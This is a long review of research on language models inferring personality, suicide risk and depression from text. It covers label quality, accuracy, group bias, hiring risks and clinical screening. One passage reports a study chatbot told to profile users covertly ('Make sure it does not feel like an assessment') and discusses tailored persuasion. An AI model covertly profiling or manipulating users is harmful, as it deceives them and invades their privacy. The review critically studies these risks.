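In March 2026, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues reported in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* that language models' personality scores agreed with self-reports at or above the usual benchmarks. They gave seven commercial models, with no training on the task, transcripts of spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries from two samples totaling just over 160 people. The average of all seven models' scores agreed with the questionnaires better than individual models' scores did, which can happen when models make different mistakes.

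In October, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no agreement between a language model's ratings and people's self-reports without training. The study used transcripts from 518 adults, who talked about their previous day and then about subjects such as coping with stress or a frightening event. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words, about as much text as the Facebook posts. GPT-5 mini rated each person from 1 to 5 on every trait. The researchers also trained several systems on 80% of the participants and tested them on the rest. One system converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, and fitted a linear regression to these embeddings. The table gives correlations with self-reports.

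| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no training | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| RoBERTa, lightly fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Embedding and regression | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, first run | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, second run | −0.14 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

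Telling GPT-5 mini to reason before scoring made little difference. Its average error was more than 1.4 points for both conscientiousness and agreeableness. People's own scores had standard deviations of 1.30 and 1.13, so giving everyone the average score would have produced smaller errors than having the model score the interviews.

Part of the problem is the questionnaire, which had only ten items, or two per trait. Its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1) ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, even a perfect judge could expect a correlation no higher than its square root, or about 0.66 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness. This limit may help explain why every method struggled with openness, but it can't explain a correlation of 0.16 for conscientiousness, since trained systems reached 0.7 on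 the same questionnaire.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the freer format of Wright's diaries and streams of thought may account for part of the difference. People who can talk about anything reveal something about themselves by what they choose, but calm and anxious firefighters will both describe a frightening call if an interviewer asks about one. The scoring method may matter too. Wright's models answered personality questions as each person would, while GPT-5 mini gave five overall ratings. GPT-5 mini is also a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, which could have weakened its results, but Zhu's team had found similarly weak results with three other models in earlier work on the same interviews. Running both scoring methods on both sets of transcripts would help separate these explanations.

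The high scores after training may also reflect differences between groups of participants rather than between individuals. The participants came from five earlier studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. The interview questions differed between the studies, so a trained model could easily identify which group someone belonged to. If the groups also differed in how conscientious they rated themselves, the model could predict conscientiousness fairly well from the group alone.

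One result fits the suspicion that the models learned to tell groups apart rather than judge individuals. A regression on a smaller embedding reached a correlation of 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people, but 0.48 after training on all 414. Learning subtle signs of character should take more examples than learning to tell a firefighter from a student. Zhu and colleagues instead point to the regression's fixed settings, which could explain the decline but not the high correlation with 82 people. Calculating the correlations within each group would test whether the models had learned more than group differences.

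Training also helped in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which used a large sample of answers to open-ended questions. Agreement with self-reports rose as the models became more sophisticated and more closely adapted to the task, and untrained models did worst. Wright's result is encouraging, but before using an untrained model on a new kind of text, researchers should test it on people who have also taken a questionnaire.

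### Friends and strangers as judges

A correlation of 0.3 may be less disappointing than it looks, because people also disagree about one another's personalities. For 68 of the Facebook users, Peters and Matz had friends' ratings from a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings had a mean correlation of 0.30 with the users' own ratings, about the same as GPT-4's did. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the friends' was 0.28.

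Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers, but the evidence for that is thin. With 68 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.50, so the friends may have been much better judges than GPT-4, or much worse. The friends' ratings are also noisier because they answered only two questions per trait, while the users answered 20.

For conscientiousness, the models' ratings matched the friends' ratings more closely than either matched the users' own, possibly because friends and models both rely on what a person does in public, such as posting late at night about an essay due the next morning. The person has more information, but may also have more reason to see themselves as organised. If so, when a model's rating differs from a self-report, the self-report may be wrong.

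The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a news release about Wright's study, reports that the models' scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. It later acknowledges that the study did not test how the models compare with friends or family. Wright and colleagues compared their results with agreement rates from other research, in which different people judged different targets. Such benchmarks help show whether a correlation is large, but they can't establish whether the models are better judges than friends or family.

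It is fairer to compare a model with strangers, since neither has met the writer. Peters and Matz cite experiments in which people judged strangers' personalities reasonably well from their bedrooms, music preferences or social media profiles. But no strangers read the posts in their own study, so it is still unclear whether GPT-4 inferred more from those 3,400 words than an attentive human reader would.

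### Groups and individuals

Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.3 with questionnaire scores. After reading thousands of words by one person, it rates them one standard deviation above average for extraversion. The best estimate of that person's questionnaire score is only 0.3 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from about 1.6 below average to 2.2 above, so the person could easily be an introvert. Without the model's rating, the range would be from 2 below to 2 above, which is about 5% wider.

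A weak measure can still be useful for comparing groups, because random errors largely cancel out in group averages. If the model's errors are unrelated to group membership, a comparison of two groups needs about 1/*r*² times as many people as it would with the questionnaire itself, or 11 times as many for a correlation of 0.3. A study that needs 400 people per group with the questionnaire would need about 4,400 with the model. That may still be worthwhile if the posts already exist and nobody has to recruit participants.

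But the assumption about errors can fail. On their questionnaires, the women in the Facebook sample scored slightly higher than the men for agreeableness and clearly higher for neuroticism. GPT-4 rated the women higher on four traits but found no significant difference in the fifth, neuroticism. A researcher who had only GPT-4's ratings would have missed the largest difference in the self-reports and wrongly concluded that women were more extraverted, and a bigger sample would have made that conclusion look more certain.

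The cause may be stereotypes in the model or differences in how men and women write on Facebook. GPT-4 ranked people about equally well within each sex, so its ratings were more reliable for comparing people of the same sex than for comparing women with men.

### Cheap measurement for research

These methods are most useful for research on people who would never fill in a questionnaire, or did not do so at the time. Researchers with 20 years of letters or blog posts could study how traits change with age, provided they had checked the model's ratings on similar writers. Clinicians might also benefit. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* notes that only about half of psychologists report routinely using standardised assessments, and argues that a person's own account could supplement questionnaires that depend on self-insight.

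For such work, ratings should also relate to something other than another rating. Li and colleagues found that researchers had mostly not tested whether models' personality scores stay stable over time or predict real outcomes, and that most studies used English texts from Western populations. Wright and colleagues have started to test the link to real outcomes, and found that their models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes as well as questionnaire answers. This makes it less likely that the models were merely picking up how people like to describe themselves.

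### Covert profiling and tailored persuasion

The instructions for the assessing chatbot in the 2024 study included "Make sure it does not feel like an assessment". Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. On a seven-point scale, they rated conversations with this chatbot 5.1 to 5.2 for naturalness, close to the 5.3 to 5.6 for the chatbot that was only getting to know them. They rated both as more natural than the plain assistant. A company could therefore use a chatbot to profile customers while making the conversation more pleasant, and the customers would have little reason to suspect it.

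Inferences from ordinary requests for help were much less accurate. Of the ten correlations for the assistant chatbot, four were significantly above zero on a one-sided test, and none was higher than 0.21. Real users send far more than 15 messages, often about matters they care about, and Peters and colleagues expect longer histories to allow better inferences. That improvement may be limited, since most of the benefit in the Facebook results came from the early posts. The evidence so far suggests that the operator's hidden instructions are a bigger privacy risk than a chat history alone.

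Profiling matters more if it can change what people do. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that language models can write persuasive messages tailored to a person's traits. They did not test whether a chatbot could persuade people using traits it had inferred itself. Errors in the inferred traits would make the persuasion weaker, because four in ten people might get a message meant for someone with the opposite trait.

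A model that often misjudges individuals may still be useful to an advertiser. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2.5% of people respond to a message that suits their level of extraversion and 2% to one that doesn't. Sending the two versions at random to a million people would produce 22,500 responses. If a model chose the version, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.3 with people's extraversion scores, it would place 60% of people in the correct half of the scale and produce 23,000 responses. The extra 500 would cost almost nothing, and the advertiser would lose little on the people the model misjudged. A political campaign in a close race might also find a gain of that size worthwhile.

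Peters and colleagues recommend rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and disclose what they have inferred about a user. Disclosure would also let people correct their profiles, which matters because many are wrong.

### Hiring

A mistaken rating can do serious harm to a job applicant. Suppose an employer rejects the half of its applicants that a model rates as less conscientious, again with a correlation of 0.3. By the same formula used for pairs, about 40% of the people it rejects would be in the more conscientious half according to their questionnaires, and 40% of those it keeps would be in the less conscientious half. This is better than chance, but too inaccurate to present to applicants as an assessment of their character.

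Errors can also differ between groups. In the chat study, GPT-4 rated participants as less conscientious than they rated themselves, by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale for those under 37 and 1.18 points for older ones. Peters and colleagues describe the ratings as relatively unbiased overall, and most of their comparisons between groups showed little difference. But an employer who ranked applicants by these scores instead of self-ratings would put older applicants at an average disadvantage of about 0.3 points.

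This can happen without any prejudice against older people in the model. In the Facebook sample, older users rated themselves as more conscientious than younger users did. A model that learns little about people from a conversation will give most of them similar ratings, so it will most underrate whichever group scores highest on the questionnaire.

The participants in these studies also had no reason to impress anyone, unlike job applicants, who can have a chatbot write their answers. The employer's model would then be judging the chatbot's writing instead of the applicant's. Zhu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned system had the highest correlations, advise against using such systems for high-stakes decisions without proper validation, ethical oversight and human review.

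## Suicide risk: what the labels mean and how well models reproduce them

Papers use "suicide risk" for four different things, and a model can be good at judging one of them and poor at the rest.

| What the label records | Question | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Did the post appear in a community for people in distress? | The website |
| Expressed ideation | Does the text express thoughts of suicide? | Readers |
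| Severity grade | Have the thoughts led to intent, a plan or an attempt? | Trained assessors using a clinical scale |
| Later outcome | Did the person go on to attempt suicide or die by it? | Medical records and death certificates |

All of these differ from strongly negative sentiment and from depression. "This is the worst company I have ever dealt with" is very negative but contains no sign of risk. Someone who writes "I haven't enjoyed anything since spring and I can barely get up" describes symptoms of depression without mentioning suicide. "I've decided I won't be here next year, and I finally feel calm" expresses suicidal thoughts in fairly positive words, so a sentiment classifier might rate it as more positive than the complaint.

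A label based on the forum where someone posts can be wrong about the writer, since people also post in depression forums to ask, for example, how to support a sister. A severity grade depends more on intent and behaviour than on how miserable someone sounds. The later outcome depends partly on what happens after the person writes, including whether anyone helps.

Models can also miss these distinctions. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, researchers first tried GPT-4o mini on a few texts with no labelled examples in the prompt. The model didn't clearly separate language about suicide from language about depression or anxiety, so they added eight labelled examples before the full test.

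### What the 2023 accuracies measured

ChatGPT reached 93% accuracy on suicide risk in March 2023, but the labels that Amin and colleagues used recorded only which forum each post came from. The accuracy therefore measured how well ChatGPT could tell posts in r/SuicideWatch and r/depression from posts in r/teenagers.

Trained annotators read 1,635 posts from r/SuicideWatch for the IEEE BigData Cup, a 2026 competition. They found no explicit mention of suicide in 611 of them (37%), according to *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026).

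That figure allows a rough estimate of how well a model could do on the 2023 test by recognising every explicit suicidal statement and nothing else. The test set had 165 posts labelled as showing risk and 331 labelled as showing none. Suppose that all 165 came from r/SuicideWatch, that 37% of them didn't mention suicide, and that none of the teenagers' posts mentioned it. The model would then miss about 62 posts and have an accuracy of 88%. ChatGPT and the bag-of-words classifier both scored higher. The 37% comes from a different sample of posts, so 88% is approximate, but a model probably needs to answer "yes" to many posts that don't mention suicide to do well on this dataset.

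The comparison group also made the task easy. Clinicians often have to work out which distressed people are thinking of suicide, but the 2023 dataset put all of those people in the same class. Models only had to distinguish them from teenagers with everyday complaints, which clinicians seldom have to do.

### Grades on the Columbia scale

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a widely used set of questions for assessing suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The questions in its screening version cover whether a person has wished to be dead, thought about suicide, thought about how, had some intention of acting, and worked out a plan. The last question covers suicide attempts and preparations for one.

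In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025) turned these six questions into seven levels, from 0 for a post unrelated to suicide to 6 for an attempt or preparations. A team that included psychologists and two trained assessors graded 1,200 short posts collected from r/SuicideWatch in December 2024. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82.

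The researchers gave the models the same posts to grade, with no examples and an instruction to go through the questions one at a time. One of the six models mentioned in the abstract is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that the researchers trained for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Average error, in levels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
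| OpenAI o3-mini | 73% | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 71% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Llama | 66% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Support vector machine | 56% | 0.90 | 0.65 |

All five language models are now old, but they clearly did better than the trained classifier. Weighted kappa makes them look even better because it weights each error by the square of its size, so an error of one level counts a thirty-sixth as much as an error of six. A model can therefore misgrade more than a quarter of the posts and still score 0.88.

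Patil and colleagues report that most errors were between adjacent levels, but their averages show that larger errors were common too. Claude misgraded 27% of the posts, and its average error across all posts was 0.45 levels, so its wrong answers were off by about 1.7 levels on average. Together with the mean squared error of 1.04, these figures imply that at least three in ten of Claude's wrong answers were off by two levels or more.

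Even a correct grade has limited meaning here, because the Columbia scale is designed for conversation. An assessor who hears about a plan can ask whether the person intends to carry it out. A post includes only what its writer happened to mention, and someone who leaves out intent may still have it.

The screener also has a question about when any suicidal behaviour took place, and behaviour within the past three months counts as high risk. The researchers' prompt left out this timing, so a post about an attempt ten years ago could get the same 6 as a post about one last week.

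### When one level decides the treatment

In the version of the screener that Patil and colleagues reproduce, high risk begins at the fourth question, which is about intention. A person who has thought about how to end their life is at level 3 if they don't intend to act and at level 4 if they have some intention of acting. Claude and o3-mini confused these two levels especially often, which is understandable when someone writes only "I don't know how much longer I can hold on".

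Suppose that 25 out of 100 posts are at level 4 or above, including 15 at exactly level 4. Model A grades ten level 2 posts as level 1, and Model B grades ten level 4 posts as level 3. Each model grades the other 90 posts correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average error, in levels | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High-risk posts flagged | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

If a service phones everyone at high risk the same day and sends everyone else a list of resources, Model A's errors don't affect what anyone receives, but Model B's errors leave ten people with only a list when they should have had a call. A model that graded level 3 posts as level 4 would lead to urgent calls to people who didn't need them, leaving less time for those who did. A service choosing a model therefore needs to know each model's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the service uses.

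Models can also err in matching treatments to risk ratings. The US Veterans Health Administration has a table with separate ratings for acute risk, over minutes to days, and chronic risk, and it lists treatments for these ratings. For *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini this table and descriptions of four fictional veterans. They compared the models' answers with those of 42 clinicians from an earlier study.

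The models rated the most acute case as less acute than the clinicians did, and the least acute case as more acute. The clinicians tended to recommend more intensive treatment when acute risk was high, but the models' recommendations followed their ratings of chronic risk. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital admission for all four veterans. Recommending admission for everyone misses no one who needs it, but doesn't help a clinician decide who does. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such errors happen.

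Oztermeli, Budak and Görmez (2026), in *Comparing ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Adolescent Psychiatric Emergencies*, gave both models structured data from the notes on 36 adolescents who had come to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. ChatGPT recommended hospitalization for 58% of them, Gemini for 36% and the clinicians for 33%.

ChatGPT and the clinicians agreed on whether a patient needed hospital admission in 41.6% of cases. That is slightly worse than chance, although the paper presents it as better agreement than Gemini achieved. If the figure covers all 36 patients, ChatGPT recommended admission for 6 of the 12 patients whom the clinicians would have admitted and 15 of the 24 whom they wouldn't. Picking 21 patients at random would produce 47% agreement on average. Gemini recommended admission about as often as the clinicians did but agreed with them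 less often than ChatGPT did, so it must have chosen largely different patients.

The clinicians' decisions aren't a perfect standard either. The clinicians had met the patients, and their decisions may have depended on practical matters, such as the family's situation, as well as on the level of risk.

### A crisis line's transcripts

Conversations with a crisis counsellor contain much more information than a short post. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German text service for people up to age 25. All the users in the sample were female and at least 14.

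Four experts from the service's suicide prevention unit rated each transcript on the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk (NGASR), a list of 16 risk factors. Most factors add one point if present, but hopelessness, depression, a suicide plan, a recent loss and a previous attempt add three each. A total of up to 4 is low risk, 5 to 8 is moderate, 9 to 11 is high, and 12 or more is very high. The researchers chose 25 transcripts for each risk level.

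The NGASR and the Columbia scale can give the same person very different risk levels. Someone with hopelessness, depression and a recent loss scores 9 on the NGASR, which is high risk, even without any suicidal thoughts. Someone with suicidal intent and a plan, but none of the other 14 factors, scores 4, which is low risk, but the Columbia screener would rate that person as high risk. Few people with a plan have no other risk factors, but the meaning of "high risk" still depends on the scale, so a model's accuracy on one scale doesn't carry over to another.

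The researchers tested a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. For each of the 16 factors, a search program picked out up to five passages from the transcript that seemed relevant, and Mixtral used only those to produce an answer. The researchers ran Mixtral 30 times with each of three kinds of prompt and at three temperature settings, and used the majority answer.

This table gives the sensitivity for each band, which is the share of that band's transcripts that Mixtral also put there. The ranges cover the three temperatures.

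| Experts' rating | No examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 50–56% | 43–50% |
| Moderate | 25% | 32–44% | 42–46% |
| High | 5% | 14–23% | 48–62% |
| Very high | 6% | 27–30% | 28–31% |

Without examples, Mixtral rated almost everyone in the top two bands too low, partly because it recognised only 4% of the suicide plans the experts had found. Each missed plan took three points off the total. Some may have been in passages the search program didn't retrieve. But the search worked the same way in all three conditions, so it can't explain why labelled examples raised sensitivity for the high band to about half or more.

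The figures for labelled examples somewhat understate how many people Mixtral would have flagged, because mistaking the high band for the very high band, or the reverse, counts as an error. Those errors wouldn't matter to a service that responded to both bands in the same way.

Mixtral was also consistently wrong. Without examples and at the lowest temperature, its 30 repeats agreed perfectly on who was at high or very high risk. The paper's adjusted measure of agreement between Mixtral and the experts was highest for the high band in this condition, at 0.67, although Mixtral found only one in twenty of those cases. Mixtral's 30 nearly identical answers may have dominated the calculation, which included only four human ratings.

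The experts found the high band difficult too. Their agreement was 0.63 for high risk and 0.91 for low risk, where 1 is perfect. But their disagreement doesn't explain all of Mixtral's errors. The experts agreed closely about social withdrawal, and Mixtral was still not much better than chance at recognising it. Mixtral was nearly perfect at recognising whether someone heard voices, which people tend to report directly.

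Some of Mixtral's reasoning was illogical. In one case, it wrote that the patient had confirmed having a suicide plan, then concluded that the patient hadn't explicitly expressed current suicidal ideation.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* concludes that large language models are suitable for initial screening but not for detailed assessment. The results don't support using Mixtral even for initial screening. A screen has to catch nearly everyone who needs a closer look, because the people it misses may never get one. A newer model that read whole transcripts might do much better, but these results can't show whether it would.

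Clinicians also miss cases. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier study of predicting suicide plans in which GPT-4 had higher sensitivity than clinicians (62% against 53%) but lower precision (60% against 70%).

### Asking for the evidence

A risk grade is easier to check if it comes with the words that led to it. The 2026 BigData Cup required systems to grade each r/SuicideWatch post, copy out the phrases that supported the grade, and identify which of 24 risk and protective factors, such as hopelessness or social support, the post mentioned. The annotators based the four grades on the Columbia scale.

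| Grade | Meaning | Share of labelled posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | No explicit mention of suicide | 37% |
| Ideation | Suicidal thoughts without a plan | 32% |
| Behavior | Suicidal thoughts with self-harm or a plan | 24% |
| Attempt | A recent or past attempt | 7% |

A copied phrase counts as correct if it contains the annotators' phrase or is part of it, provided neither is more than three times as long as the other. If the annotators marked "can't go on", then "I can't go on like this" is correct, but the whole post usually isn't.

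The published entries used trained models, so their results show how well a system can learn these annotators' labels, not how well a chatbot would assign them from instructions alone. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model. On posts by people with no posts in the training data, their combined system scored a weighted F1 of 0.84 for the grade. MentalRoBERTa, a smaller specialist model, scored 0.76.

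In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li, Li and Gao (2026) also reached a weighted F1 of 0.84, using a newer Qwen model, but their best system recognised only 74% of the posts that reported an attempt. This weakness has little effect on weighted F1 because each grade counts in proportion to its number of posts, and Attempt is the rarest. A system that scored 0.85 on the other three grades and zero on Attempt would still have a weighted F1 of 0.79.

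Telling whether a post mentions suicide is much easier than choosing the right grade. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used DeBERTa, a small language model, and achieved a weighted F1 of 0.81. Their counts imply that the system recognised 96% of the posts that mentioned suicide, since it put only 37 of those 1,024 posts in the Indicator class. It correctly put 84% of the other posts in that class. But it gave the wrong grade to 36% of the posts that reported an attempt.

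The 96% matters most to a moderator who reads every flagged post, but the 36% matters more if the grade decides who gets help first. The labels may not be ideal for setting priorities, though, because Attempt includes attempts from long ago.

Li, Li and Gao's system had an F1 of 0.76 for identifying supporting phrases. Because it could only copy from the post, it couldn't invent evidence. The researchers point out that the model may not have based its grade on the copied words, since it had read the whole post. A moderator can still use the phrases to check quickly whether the grade is plausible.

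Hu and colleagues' system gives no evidence phrases when it grades a post as Indicator. This keeps its answers consistent, but when the grade is wrong, moderators don't see the evidence that might have alerted them. The training labels were less consistent, and the researchers removed 23 Indicator posts that had evidence phrases before training this part of the system.

### Depression

Depression datasets have similar labeling problems. Zhang (2026) limited a review of text-based detection to studies with standard depression labels because earlier reviews had included studies with weak or inconsistent labels.

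*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on Reddit posts without giving them examples. The best, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had a micro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for BART, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the dataset. Micro-F1 is a single score calculated from the combined counts of correct and incorrect answers for all the labels.

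Annotators had marked the posts for eight emotions associated with depression, such as emptiness and worthlessness. The scores therefore measure agreement with the annotators about emotions, and nobody had checked whether the writers had depression.

Gulino and Petrucci also combined the emotions into a severity score. Suicidal intent adds three points, hopelessness and worthlessness add two each, and the other five add one each. A total of 2 to 4 means mild depression, and 7 or more means severe. A post expressing only suicidal intent would score 3, or "mild", while a post expressing sadness, emptiness, loneliness, hopelessness and worthlessness would score 7, or "severe", without mentioning suicide. Such a score could reasonably help track depressive language in a community, but using it to decide which posts need an urgent reply would be dangerous.

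When the researchers applied the score to posts from 2024 and 2025, Gemma rated about 43% of r/depression posts as severe, compared with about 3% of r/anxiety posts. The difference suggests the score varies with what people write about. But the researchers had no diagnoses or questionnaires from the writers, so the difference doesn't show that 43% is the right figure.

Studies with clinical labels vary too much to give a reliable average. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026), Leung, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models and pooled eight that tested screening or diagnosis. GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77%. The pooled studies covered anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicidality as well as depression, so these figures aren't specific to depression.

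The GPT-4 average is based on only four estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 38% to 97%. The prediction interval, the range where the result of another similar study would likely fall, is 2% to 100%. The average is therefore almost no guide to how GPT-4 would perform in a particular clinic.

Suicide risk has been harder to detect than depression when researchers have tested both tasks on the same texts. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, the best general-purpose model given no examples had an AUROC of 0.73 for detecting suicide risk from patients' writing about themselves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

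### Predicting later attempts and deaths

Researchers tried to predict suicide for decades before language models existed, with little success. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction of later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths was only slightly better than chance and hadn't improved over that period. However, few of the studies combined several risk factors, so the result doesn't rule out better prediction from models that do.

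Recognising suicidal statements more accurately would have limited benefit, because in the studies McHugh and colleagues pooled, most people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed.

McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, tested whether general-purpose models could predict deaths from hospital discharge notes. They started with about 458,000 adults treated at two Massachusetts medical centres between 2005 and 2014, and identified 1,995 who later died by suicide or accident. They included accidents because death certificates sometimes misclassify suicides. They matched each of these patients with five others of similar age, sex, race, insurance and general health.

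Without any training on the task, the models estimated a patient's risk of suicide over the next 12 months from a note and a list of risk and protective factors. The researchers evaluated the estimates with the c-statistic, a version of AUROC that accounts for how long people survived. GPT-4o scored 0.67. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored 0.64 with or without extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

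A model with a score of 0.67 ranks the patient who died earlier as higher risk about two times in three. McCoy and Perlis conclude that this isn't accurate enough for clinical use. The matching made the task harder, because a model could gain little by using, for example, differences in risk by age and sex. Including accidents also complicates the result, because a model might have picked up on heavy drug use, which makes both fatal accidents and suicide more likely. For recorded suicides alone, the small reasoning model's estimates had a similar relationship with the outcome, but the result was much less certain because there were far fewer deaths.

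The estimates did separate groups of patients by risk. In the quarter of patients that the small reasoning model rated most at risk, 10% had died by suicide or accident within 401 days. In the lowest-rated quarter, it took 1,710 days to reach 10%. These rates apply only to this sample, which the researchers selected so that one patient in six had died by suicide or accident.

*Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) included more than twice as many deaths, all recorded suicides. It compared 4,584 veterans who died by suicide with 22,657 who were alive on the same dates. The researchers used older language models, not chatbots, to turn text into numbers, and trained a separate classifier on those numbers. They removed everything clinicians had written in the last six days to avoid relying on notes about the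 final crisis.

The best AUROC from the notes alone was 0.64. Adding structured information such as diagnoses, prescriptions and visits raised the best AUROC to 0.75. The researchers had matched the veterans on the risk score that the Veterans Health Administration already calculates, so the notes could help only by adding information that the score didn't capture. The notes added least for veterans with the highest risk scores, among whom the best language model had an AUROC of 0.61 with a month of notes and 0.52, close to guessing, with nine months.

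In both studies, the models read what clinicians had written about patients, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could predict a suicide attempt from a person's own posts or messages. Those might contain things the person never told a doctor, but they would lack the medical history that helped most in the veterans' study.

A weak prediction can still be useful if it leads to good care. The Veterans Health Administration uses its risk score to identify the 0.1% of veterans at highest estimated risk, and their clinicians then contact them. According to *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk*, an evaluation found that the programme was followed by fewer suicide attempts, fewer psychiatric admissions and more safety plans. The evaluation found no change in deaths by suicide, possibly because there were too few deaths to detect one.

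## Indirect signs and long conversations

A forum post that reads "I keep thinking about ending my life" is among the easiest to judge. The writer states the thought directly and the post contains little else, so annotators would seldom disagree about it. Hu and colleagues' small trained model recognised 96% of the posts that mentioned suicide.

Suicidal thoughts are often harder to recognize when people confide in a chatbot. Some people imply these thoughts without stating them, which researchers call implicit suicidal ideation. For example, "I've found a good home for the dog, so that's one less thing to sort out" could come from someone who is moving abroad or from someone who doesn't expect to be alive next month. Other people state the thought plainly, but late in a long conversation about something else. After 150 messages about a cover letter, someone might add, "I don't really want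 to be alive when they reply."

These messages call for different abilities. For the message about the dog, a model has to infer something the text doesn't state, without raising an alarm about everyone who rehomes a pet. The remark about the cover letter needs little inference, and the model only has to judge it as it would have at the start of the conversation.

### Thoughts that a message only implies

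Implied suicidal thoughts are hard to label because a reader can only guess at them. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write the messages, so the researchers knew what each one was supposed to imply.

The roughly 1,200 cases combine three elements. The first is a mental association, such as linking oneself with death, taken from a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words about themselves and others with words about life and death. The second is a distorted habit of thought, such as treating one failure as part of an endless pattern. The third is a source of stress, such as debt or a failing relationship. One resulting message compares life to a drawn-out film whose ending the speaker may not want to see.

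Eight models replied to these messages as if in a private conversation, and GPT-4 graded the replies. It gave up to 20 points for each of five qualities, including empathy and practical support, and judged whether each reply was acceptable overall. An acceptable reply had to clearly encourage the person to seek help from professionals or other people. It could not dismiss the person's feelings, deepen their hopelessness, offer generic reassurance or encourage reliance on AI.

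In an earlier version of the paper, which used slightly different instructions for the models, GPT-4 accepted 86% of the replies from Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 36% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Acceptance rates for the other six models were between 40% and 64%. Average scores ranged only from 72 to 83 out of 100, probably because a kind and fluent reply gets most of the points even if it never mentions getting help.

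These scores are based on replies, so they measure recognition imperfectly. A model might detect the implied thought but fail to recommend help, or it might pass without detecting it by recommending counselling to anyone who sounds sad. Every case in the set expressed suicidal thoughts, so false alarms could not lower a model's score.

The researchers also tried telling the models to respond carefully and that the person had been reflecting on purpose, belonging and meaning. The share of replies that scored below 60, which the paper counts as harmful, fell for seven of the eight models. For the larger Llama it fell from 14% to 6%. The paper concludes that such warnings help, but GPT-4 also accepted fewer replies from six of the eight models, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate dropped from 61% to 34%. The hint may have led some models to discuss the meaning of life instead of suggesting that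 the person talk to someone.

Because GPT-4 wrote the messages and graded the replies, the test may favour models that associate the same language with despair as GPT-4 does. Two people with a background in clinical psychology and counselling checked its grading, but only on 40 replies. All eight models tested are also now old.

Mpathic, a Seattle company specialising in AI safety, released a test of six models on 12 May 2026. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed its 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Trained clinicians then scored the replies for how well the model detected the risk, interpreted it and responded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harmful replies. GeekWire reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the signs were obvious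 but was weaker on subtle early ones.

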